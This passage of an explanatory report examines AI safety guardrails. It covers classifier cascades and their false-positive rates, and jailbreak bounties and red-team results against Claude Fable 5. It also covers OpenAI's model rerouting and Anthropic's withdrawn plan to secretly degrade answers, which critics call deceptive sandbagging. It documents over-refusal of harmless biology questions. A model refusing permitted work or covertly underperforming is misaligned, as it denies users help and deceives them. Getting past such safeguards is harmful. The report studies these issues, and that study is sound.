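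Claude Fable 5 uses the same arrangement against cybersecurity misuse. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything suspicious to a separately trained language model. The system then uses the outputs of both to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the language model on harmful exchanges and on attacks from its own automated testers, giving extra weight to long tasks in which Claude uses tools because these make large-scale abuse possible.

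By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 said the probe escalates "cyber related" traffic, where the June card had said suspicious traffic. This may only be a change of wording. If the probe now sorts by topic, it works more like OpenAI's system, whose first stage Cunningham and colleagues describe as a topic filter. A topic filter sends more harmless requests to the second stage, but it doesn't have to detect intent.

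### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only 1.9% of its flags are right. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

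where h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests caught and f is the share of harmless requests flagged. With h at one in 10,000, almost everything depends on f. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 95 requests in a million, some fifty times fewer than it does.

Adding a second stage is an easier way to improve the result. Suppose it reviews only the flagged requests, keeps 95% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the false ones. About 90 harmful and 250 harmless requests remain flagged, so the share of correct flags rises to about 27%, but the system now misses about 10 harmful requests instead of 5.

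A provider could reasonably show a refusal notice on those odds, but it would be wrong to close accounts over a single flag, because nearly three in four of the closed accounts would belong to innocent people. The share of harmful requests in chat traffic is not public. If it were the same as in this example, at least 400 of the 500 refusals per million in Anthropic's December trial would have been mistakes.

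### When a second layer helps

Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice may cover the holes in another. How much this helps depends on how often the layers miss the same requests. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and either one can block a request. If their errors are independent, the second layer misses a tenth of what got past the first, so 1% gets through. If both layers miss the same requests, 10% still gets through.

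Error rates also depend on whether one flag is enough to block a request. In a two-stage design, the second layer checks only what the first has flagged, so it can't catch anything the first missed. The table is based on the assumption that each layer also wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests.

| Rule for blocking | Errors of the two layers | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
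|---|---|---|---|
| Either layer flags | Independent | 1% | 1% |
| Either layer flags | Identical | 10% | 0.5% |
| Both layers flag | Independent | 19% | 0.0025% |
| Both layers flag | Identical | 10% | 0.5% |

Engineers can avoid most of the extra misses in the third row by giving the first stage a low threshold, because a wrong flag there only leads to another check. Cunningham and colleagues did this in their two-classifier cascade, setting the first classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

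The errors of real guardrail layers fall somewhere between independent and identical. Majhi and colleagues compared a word-based classifier with a small neural network and found that 23% of their errors overlapped. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of examples. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

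These measurements come from fixed sets of prompts, but a determined attacker keeps changing a request until it gets past every layer. The attacker is therefore searching for the cases that all the layers miss, so multiplying the layers' separate miss rates will usually make a product look safer than it is.

### Cheap pipelines and specialized guardrails

Majhi and colleagues also built a pipeline that uses a pattern filter, then a word-based classifier, then a small neural network. When the prompts resembled the training data, the middle stage settled 80% of them with little loss of accuracy. The pipeline cost as little as a fifth as much as running the neural network on every prompt.

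However, the word-based classifier labeled 72% of attacks from unfamiliar sources as harmless with high confidence, so they never reached the neural network. Sending a fifth of the prompts from unfamiliar sources to the last stage raised the pipeline's F1 score from 0.435 to 0.573. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of attacks caught.) A cascade can save money safely only if its first stage assigns low confidence to the prompts it is likely to misclassify, which this one often failed to do.

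Another approach divides guardrails by type of harm. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that one model has trouble learning boundaries as different as those for hate speech and for an agent that deletes emails without permission. They assembled 32,460 examples in 15 categories of harm and built a router that sends each conversation to one or more of five specialist guardrails, or to none if it looks safe. To cover a new kind of threat, engineers can train one more specialist and update the router without changing the other specialists.

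The specialists did only slightly better than the best single model. Without further training, existing guard models correctly separated safe from unsafe in 45% to 77% of cases. After training on the new examples, the best single model and the specialists both reached 89.2%. On examples from sources left out of training, the specialists scored 87.1% and the best single model 84.8%. The specialists were also a little better at naming the type of harm, but every system was much worse at this on the unfamiliar sources.

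Scores near 89% may overstate how well a guardrail would work in live traffic, because the benchmark contains roughly as many unsafe examples as safe ones, while most real requests are harmless. A guardrail that wrongly flagged a tenth of harmless requests would stop about 100,000 in every million. It would need a much stricter threshold, or another stage behind it, before a chat product could use it to block people.

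### False positives in Claude Fable 5

At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% from the December trial, because a session may contain many requests and the trial concerned only weapons of mass destruction. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, much of biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model and the development of rival models. Anthropic's figure also includes correct flags.

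A guardrail's error rate in one subject can be much higher than its average. The *False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test in June 2026, gave 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked 11 of 15 on virology and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test covered a single point in time and had few questions per subject, but chance is unlikely to explain 15 blocks out of 15 in biology.

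Anthropic reports an over-refusal rate of at most 0.49% for Fable 5, which seems to contradict this. But the two tests used different questions, and Anthropic ran its test with model switching on. If Opus 4.8 answered a flagged question instead, Anthropic presumably didn't count it as a refusal. A biology student using the Claude app might therefore have had every question answered, but rarely by Fable 5.

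Some blocking of harmless requests is deliberate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk uses that could serve attackers or defenders, and benign uses. It adds a "safety margin" around the requests it most wants to stop, within which the classifier also blocks requests that are probably fine. This margin was wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5 was briefly withdrawn in June 2026 and returned with a new classifier. The classifier stopped a newly reported bypass in over 99% of cases, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted Anthropic's warning that harmless coding and debugging requests would trigger the new guardrails more often.

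Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive programming work than Fable 5, though still more than Claude Opus 5. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, while still blocking the same search in compiled programs. Fable 5.1 therefore allowed some requests that Fable 5 had blocked on purpose three months earlier, so a falling block rate doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has become more accurate.

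### Attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards

The best evidence on misses comes from people and programs trying to get past the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran a public bounty on Claude Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By June 5, 2026, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that each worked on a single task. Both tasks were simpler ones with legitimate as well as harmful uses. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

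Anthropic also had an automated tester try to make several models complete a set of short attack tasks. With each model's safeguards on, the tester succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its earlier models could usually do, so the low figure for Fable 5 should reflect its safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got answers to single harmful questions within hours and some multi-step malicious work after about two more days, but it could not reliably get long tasks completed. Another outside partner tested 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single requests, and none worked. The contrast suggests that tests with published jailbreaks are a poor way to predict how well a system will resist a skilled team developing its own.

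The system card lists several reasons for caution about the bounties. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself. The public bounty's safeguards were not identical to Fable 5's, because each model needs its own probe. The institute's results were interim, and it warned against comparing Fable 5's safeguards with others by how long its attacks took.

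How early a guardrail intervenes also matters. In Anthropic's test of software exploitation, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99%), but on average only after 27 turns. The model may have done useful work for an attacker before the flag.

Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but not to be unbreakable, and plans to update them if a universal jailbreak becomes public. In September 2026 it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5 or 5.1. Anthropic calls a jailbreak critical if it is easy to find and use, works on many tasks and gives attackers a large advantage, so narrower or more difficult ones may well exist.

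## What happened when ChatGPT began switching models for safety reasons?

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some emotional messages in ChatGPT to a different model from the one the user had picked. In February 2026, it began sending some cybersecurity requests in Codex, its programming assistant, to an older model. A guardrail triggered the switch in both products, and some paying customers worked out what was happening before they saw any notice on screen.

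### The plan for people in distress

OpenAI was under pressure at the time over how ChatGPT responded to people in crisis. In late August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. The American Bazaar described another case, in which Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had a history of mental illness, killed his mother and himself after allegedly using ChatGPT to confirm his belief in a conspiracy against him.

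On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the person had first selected. OpenAI argued that reasoning models take longer to work through the context. In its tests, they had also followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted attempts to get around them.

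Switching models for safety reasons was a small technical step, since the GPT-5 router was already choosing between fast and reasoning models. It was a bigger change for users, because the new system could override their choice of model, whereas the router had acted for people who left the choice to it.

### What users found and what OpenAI confirmed

Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model seemed to be writing some of the replies. They were unusually attentive because many of them had protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August. OpenAI had restored it for paying subscribers after those protests.

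The Decoder reported that in tests by a user called Lex, ChatGPT often sent even harmless emotional or personal messages to a model labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety". It did the same with questions about the model's persona or awareness. Users also identified a second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to take over when a message might be asking for something illegal.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on September 28 in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to handle them with extra care. It routed each message separately, switches were temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

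Suppose someone using GPT-4o to plan a trip mentions that a parent died during their last trip. A GPT-5 model might answer that message, and GPT-4o would then answer the next one, about hotels. The user would see a single conversation, perhaps with an odd change of tone in the middle.

Turley confirmed the switching but not the details that users had inferred. The model he described could well be the one labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety", but he didn't name it, and he didn't mention illegal requests or questions about awareness. The users' tests make it likely that harmless messages could trigger a switch, but the tests were too informal to show how often this happened.

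He described a wider trigger than the one OpenAI had announced on September 2. The announcement referred to acute distress, which is rare, but his phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" could include grief, a breakup or an argument with a friend.

### Protection against consent

GPT-4o was a poor choice for these messages. The Decoder reported that the sycophantic version OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had even affirmed destructive emotions. A person in crisis is also badly placed to compare models, and may prefer one for the agreeableness that makes it dangerous. If a better model is available, switching to it for a message or two seems a modest intervention, because the person still gets an answer.

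Many subscribers objected to the switching. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield quoted one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "UI theater". Subscribers were paying partly for the right to choose a model, and they had no setting to turn the switching off. Nield accepted that OpenAI had a responsibility to vulnerable users, especially young ones, but compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house.

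Turley compared the safety switch to how ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to a reasoning model. He said the goal was always to give answers that fit the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. This is a reasonable reply to people worried about getting worse answers. It answers the objection about consent less well, because subscribers who picked GPT-4o, unlike those on the automatic setting, had not agreed to let OpenAI choose the model.

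OpenAI could also have kept the switch and labeled each switched reply. A label might make a distressed person feel judged, or help people learn which words to avoid, but Turley didn't make either argument in his statement. Naming the model on request helps only people who already suspect a switch, and they then have to trust the model to identify itself correctly.

### Did the answers improve?

Within days, OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an October 3 update made GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, as good as GPT-5 Thinking at answering people in distress. From then on, sensitive messages went to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected the automatic setting or a model without reasoning. People got replies sooner, and the original reason for using a slower model no longer applied.

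The main figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the models' answers. OpenAI compared the October version of GPT-5 Instant with the August version and with GPT-4o.

| Subject | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Acceptable answers in automated tests, August and October versions | Estimated fall in undesired answers in live use since August |
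|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% (677 answers) | 27% and 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 answers) | 77% and 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% (507 answers) | 50% and 97% | about 80% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most relevant evidence for a person moved off GPT-4o, because they compare that model directly with its replacement. The new model did substantially better, but it still gave about 48 undesired answers on suicide and self-harm for every 100 from GPT-4o. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

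The jump from 27% to 92% is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low. OpenAI also used the same definitions of a good answer to train the model and to grade it. The addendum reports small losses elsewhere. For example, accuracy on short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

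These results compare models, so they mostly don't test the switch itself. A good replacement model helps only if the detector picks the right messages, and OpenAI's figures don't include how many distressed messages it misses or how many ordinary ones it reroutes. The live-use estimate for suicide and self-harm comes closest to a test of the whole system, because OpenAI attributes it to additional safeguards as well as the new model, but it doesn't separate their effects.

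Like any guardrail that looks for something rare, the detector can be fairly accurate and still be wrong most of the times it fires. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, around 96% of its switches would be unnecessary. Complaints that harmless messages triggered a switch are therefore to be expected, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives.

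Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to help at different rates in the app and through the API. Safety routing may also explain part of that gap, but their audit can't separate its effect from those of the app's other layers.

### Context across a conversation

A system that judges one message at a time can miss a danger that builds up slowly. A question about medicine doses looks ordinary on its own but alarming after an hour of talk about hopelessness. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described two measures to address this. The company trained its models to give more weight to earlier messages. It also introduced safety summaries, short notes that another model writes about earlier conversations in rare, high-risk cases. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious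 safety concern.

In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests spread over several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI designed these cases to be difficult and reported the gains without the starting rates, so readers can't calculate how many responses failed.

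The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Accuracy matters here because a mistaken note about someone's state of mind could affect several later conversations. Users in OpenAI's tests showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

This work changes the information the answering model receives, so it can make a reply safer without switching models. It also avoids the sudden shift in tone that GPT-4o's users disliked. But it requires the product to keep sensitive notes about people, which switching models for a single message does not.

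### The end of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model the previous August because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which is probably hundreds of thousands of people given ChatGPT's size. They had 15 days' notice, although Altman had earlier promised "plenty of notice" of any retirement, according to ITPro.

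GPT-4o stayed available through the API at the time, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so developers could still offer it without ChatGPT's safety routing.

The most bitter form of the dispute ended when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but ChatGPT continued to switch models for safety reasons. OpenAI kept this safety switching in September 2026, when it withdrew automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers. The model ChatGPT switches to must have changed, because OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o.

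### Suspected hacking in Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A High model could remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks but was taking precautions anyway (Fortune, 2026).

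OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one precaution as routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. A fast classifier first flags content related to cybersecurity. A second model then assesses whether that content is harmful, high-risk or acceptable. The high-risk category includes advanced techniques useful to both defenders and attackers.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the second model caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of its flags on prompts were correct. It caught 88.8% of the assistant responses it should have flagged, and 24.1% of those flags were correct. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous activity. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours against a version with this monitor switched on.

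Part of the difficulty is that attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from an owner who wants to fix them or someone who plans to exploit them. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted its classifiers.

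### Notice and wrongly flagged users

That warning didn't help users recognize a switch when it happened. *Ask HN* (2026), a February 12 post on the forum Hacker News, reported that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, although the account was set to GPT-5.3-Codex. The switch later returned even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI.

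A user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quoted what appears to be a company statement that it planned to add notices about rerouting throughout Codex. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI started rerouting users before it had built a way to tell them.

By April, a message in the product notified users of a switch, and a field in the response logs named the model, according to Vaughan's (2026) developer guide, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*. Repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user obtained verified access or the restriction ended. Vaughan also cited dozens of reported false positives, including one from a person who was only reorganizing user interface code.

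Another developer complained in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* that a warning identified neither the prompt that triggered it nor the policy at issue. A developer who doesn't know which prompt caused a flag can't do much to avoid another. Such reports come from the people affected and can't establish an error rate, but they are what one would expect from a monitor with the precision OpenAI published.

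OpenAI later experimented with giving Codex users a choice when a request to GPT-5.6 needed an additional safety check. They could wait for the result or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promised that Codex would not change models through this control without telling the user. If an account sent too many risky requests, OpenAI could still temporarily check everything that account sent to the larger GPT-5.6 models, including work unrelated to security or biology.

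The newer version of that help page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions the retry. After a check, the product now either shows the answer or withholds it. But OpenAI still reroutes some requests, since its autumn 2026 troubleshooting guide for verified customers lists a message that a request went to a fallback model.

Developers who use the API get different treatment. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that suspicious activity above a threshold leads to an error and a temporary loss of access to the model. An error is more disruptive than a weaker answer, but nobody can mistake it for a response from the model they requested. If a developer's program doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, one person's requests can cut off the whole organization.

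### Verified access

OpenAI vets people who do legitimate security work and refuses fewer of their requests for tasks such as analyzing malware, but it still blocks requests to steal credentials. The program, now called Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red does so on GPT-6 Astra. Individuals need a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key, and the program isn't available in every region.

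OpenAI tells verified customers that its systems may still block, slow or reroute requests that look high-risk or too ambiguous. The verification process is also a lot of trouble for a programmer who only writes login pages and was flagged by a classifier's mistake.

### Why one switch goes up and the other down

OpenAI wants a better model to answer people in distress because a bad answer can hurt them, but a less capable model to handle suspected hacking because a good answer can help an attacker hurt someone else. Researchers who study routers consider it a flaw when a jailbreak reaches a weaker model, because that model may be more likely to give a harmful answer. Under its Codex policy, OpenAI deliberately uses a weaker model and relies on any harmful answer being less useful.

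Switching to an older model for safety works only if that model is worse at attacks, and the evidence on GPT-5.2 was mixed. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 10 of 11 simulated network attacks, while the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 completed 7. But in tests by the security company Irregular, the older model had higher success rates at network attacks (100% against 86%) and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (80% against 72%). Irregular used different software to run the older model, which may explain some of the difference. GPT-5.2 also complied slightly better with OpenAI's cybersecurity policy in OpenAI's own tests, so part of the protection may have come from its caution.

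The two policies also harm users differently when the detector is wrong. Someone who mentions a sad memory and gets a reply from GPT-5 may dislike the tone, but the reply is probably at least as good. A programmer whom the monitor mistakes for an attacker gets worse code, possibly for days. The programmer can apply for verified access, but a user wrongly flagged as distressed has no comparable way to prove otherwise, and in 2025 OpenAI didn't let adults opt out of the emotional routing.

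## How did Anthropic release one model as two products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with guardrails that pass certain requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights, but Anthropic lifted some of the guardrails and offered it only to vetted partners. OpenAI had added its safety switches to existing products, whereas Anthropic designed Fable with one and announced it on the first day. Anthropic also planned one intervention that users would not see, but dropped the plan within two days.

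### Same weights, different safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend critical software. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before Fable's launch to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards.

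Both products cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so vetted partners paid nothing extra for the version with fewer restrictions.

A fallback is meant to give honest users an answer while giving attackers less help. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable would pass to it. That is truer of the hardest tasks than of borderline ones. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic investigated and found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same ones, so switching to it does little to stop an attacker who makes requests at that level.

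The name "Mythos 5" also covers three different configurations. Glasswing partners got the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate program for biologists, which would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Its launch post described that version both as Mythos 5 and as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. In the system card, "Mythos 5" usually means the model tested with no safeguards at all. A partner who reads a result for "Mythos 5" may therefore not have the configuration that Anthropic tested.

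### What Fable 5 passes on

The classifiers added for Fable 5 look for four subjects. The first is cybersecurity, where they cover a broad range of offensive work, including writing code to exploit a vulnerability, scouting a target, and moving from one computer to another inside its network.

The second is biology and chemistry. Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but Fable 5 at launch handed off most requests in both fields. Anthropic explained the change with a test on the viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Without special training, Mythos-class models were better than models built for protein work at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. That skill could help someone design a therapy or a dangerous virus.

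The third is distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. The individual questions used to collect those answers can be harmless, but Anthropic worries that the resulting model would have much of Fable's ability without its safeguards.

The fourth subject is the development of the most advanced language models, called frontier models. Anthropic's examples are the software for a model's first and largest stage of training, the systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. The launch post left this subject out of its list of classifiers, and at first Fable 5 handled it differently from the other three.

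### Apps, API and other interfaces

What happens to a flagged request depends on how it reached Fable. The web, desktop and phone apps automatically send it to the most recent Opus model and tell the user which model handled it. For example, a student whose question about viral replication is flagged in the Claude app gets an answer from Opus and a notice that Opus handled it.

If a developer sends the same question through the API, the servers block it by default and return a reason, including the category of classifier that fired. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the refusal has the status code that web servers use for success. A program that checks only for errors could treat the refusal as a finished answer and show its user a blank reply. OpenAI's API returns an error when it stops suspicious cybersecurity work, which is harder for a program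 to overlook.

Developers can write their own code to retry with another model, or they can have Anthropic's servers do it by adding a setting to the request. With that setting, they either accept the fallback model Anthropic recommends or name one themselves, and the response records the switch. Two companies can therefore both advertise an assistant "powered by Fable 5" when one refuses a flagged question and the other passes it to Opus.

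In some other Claude interfaces, which the system card doesn't name, the fallback is automatic and developers can't turn it off. The software records each fallback as an event in the session.

Switching models partway through a long conversation takes extra computation that users don't see. The servers store a model's processing of the earlier text so that it needn't be repeated for each new message. A second model can't use that stored work and has to process the whole conversation from the start. Anthropic refunds the cost of this extra processing to API customers who retry on another model, and doesn't charge for a request that Fable refuses before producing any output.

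### Complaints about harmless requests

At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, an average from early data, and said that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. If each session had a 5% chance of a fallback, someone who held ten sessions would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. But the fallbacks must have been concentrated among people who asked about biology, chemistry or security, so despite the low average, a nurse might have seen them daily and a historian never.

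The examples that spread were of Fable refusing harmless requests. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* described a test in which Fable refused to discuss mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Fable and Opus both rightly refused a request for instructions to make anthrax. Anthropic replied to such criticism that broad safeguards had let customers use the model sooner.

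*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke, and quotes an observer's remark that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users complained that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

Anthropic had expected this. It later said it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because narrowing the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This choice is defensible for a company weighing a rare catastrophe against frequent annoyance, but it meant that programmers and office workers got most of the benefit of an early launch while biologists bore most of the burden.

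### The hidden safeguard

According to the first version of the system card, Fable 5 would respond less effectively to requests about developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. It would still answer under its own name rather than use a fallback. Willison (2026) quoted the passage on June 10 in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, after the writer Jonathon Ready had found it in the 319-page document.

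Anthropic named three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the servers add to the model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra weights, which the servers can switch on for flagged requests without changing the original weights. With this last method, a slightly different model would, strictly speaking, have answered under Fable's name.

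If an engineer had asked why a training run spread over a thousand chips kept slowing down, Fable might have given a plausible but second-rate answer, and the engineer could have spent days on it. The engineer could not have told from the reply whether the answer was deliberately weak or an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic estimated that the intervention would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Anthropic also said, in the original wording quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that Claude would still respond helpfully and that the company expected little other effect on the model's behavior.

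### Why Anthropic restricted this work, and why it hid the restriction

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It feared that Claude would speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also pointed out that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Enforcing the ban through software would avoid helping the companies most willing to break it.

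Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard only when it made it visible. If a notice appears whenever a request triggers the safeguard, an engineer can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. A visible safeguard therefore needs a classifier that covers a wide range of requests related to the forbidden work and withstands repeated attempts, which takes time to build. A hidden safeguard gives the engineer no such signal, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly, release it quickly and expect very few false positives.

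This is a sound account of how people attack classifiers, but it treats all false positives as equally harmful. Someone wrongly flagged by a visible safeguard gets slightly worse answers, but knows it and can complain or use another product. The hidden safeguard would have given wrongly flagged users worse work without telling them, and they would have trusted it. Outsiders also couldn't have checked the promise of few false positives, because the people affected had no way to find out.

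### The objections

Willison disliked both the restriction and the secrecy. He thought the justification, based on the idea of AI systems speeding up their own development, was rather like science fiction. He was "not at all keen" on a model that silently corrupted its answers about chip design to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises a different objection, that the hidden safeguard plausibly steered Claude against its own constitution. That document sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and it calls for Claude to help as well as it can or make its failures clear, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". (Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance.) Anthropic could train the model to be open about its limits and then add software that made the product conceal them.

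Forethought, a research organization, was more worried about what the episode showed was technically possible. A company could use the same methods to make an honest model less honest on a sensitive question, or an impartial one favor a particular government. It could apply them only to members of one political party, or to one person. Such a change would be much easier to hide than a change in training, because the company could introduce or withdraw it quickly and most users would never encounter it. Governments might also press a company to use these methods if they knew it had them.

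These warnings are about future conduct, and Forethought doesn't accuse Anthropic of any of it. In Anthropic's favor, it published the policy before anyone discovered it, even if few customers read a document of that length. OpenAI's rerouting in Codex was a milder intervention, but at least one user learned of it from the program's logs.

One can also accept the aim and reject only the method, as Anthropic soon did when it kept the restriction but made it visible. This position seems the most persuasive. A company may decline to help its competitors, as many do, but customers can't plan around secretly degraded help the way they can around a refusal.

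### The reversal

After a large outcry from researchers, Anthropic changed the policy on June 11. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statements. Anthropic told WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests about frontier model development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. API customers would get a reason for each refusal.

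Anthropic reasoned that this openness meant more false positives, because a safeguard that people can probe has to be broader, but it did not estimate how many more. The old classifier was meant to affect such a small share of traffic that the new one would have to be far broader before the extra false positives outweighed the benefit of openness for users.

Anthropic rewrote the system card the same day but kept a section on how the hidden version might have affected the model's welfare, which the company assesses alongside safety. It marked those concerns as relating to the earlier design.

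Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Forethought wanted a more lasting commitment. It proposed that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions, and that they prominently announce any disclosed ones. An employee who found a breach would have clear grounds to report it. Forethought also proposed a "system spec", a public description of how the whole deployed system behaves, to supplement the documents that describe only how a model should behave. As Forethought concedes, such pledges would be weak protection until outsiders could verify them, but the same is true of the model specifications companies already publish.

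### Changes since the launch

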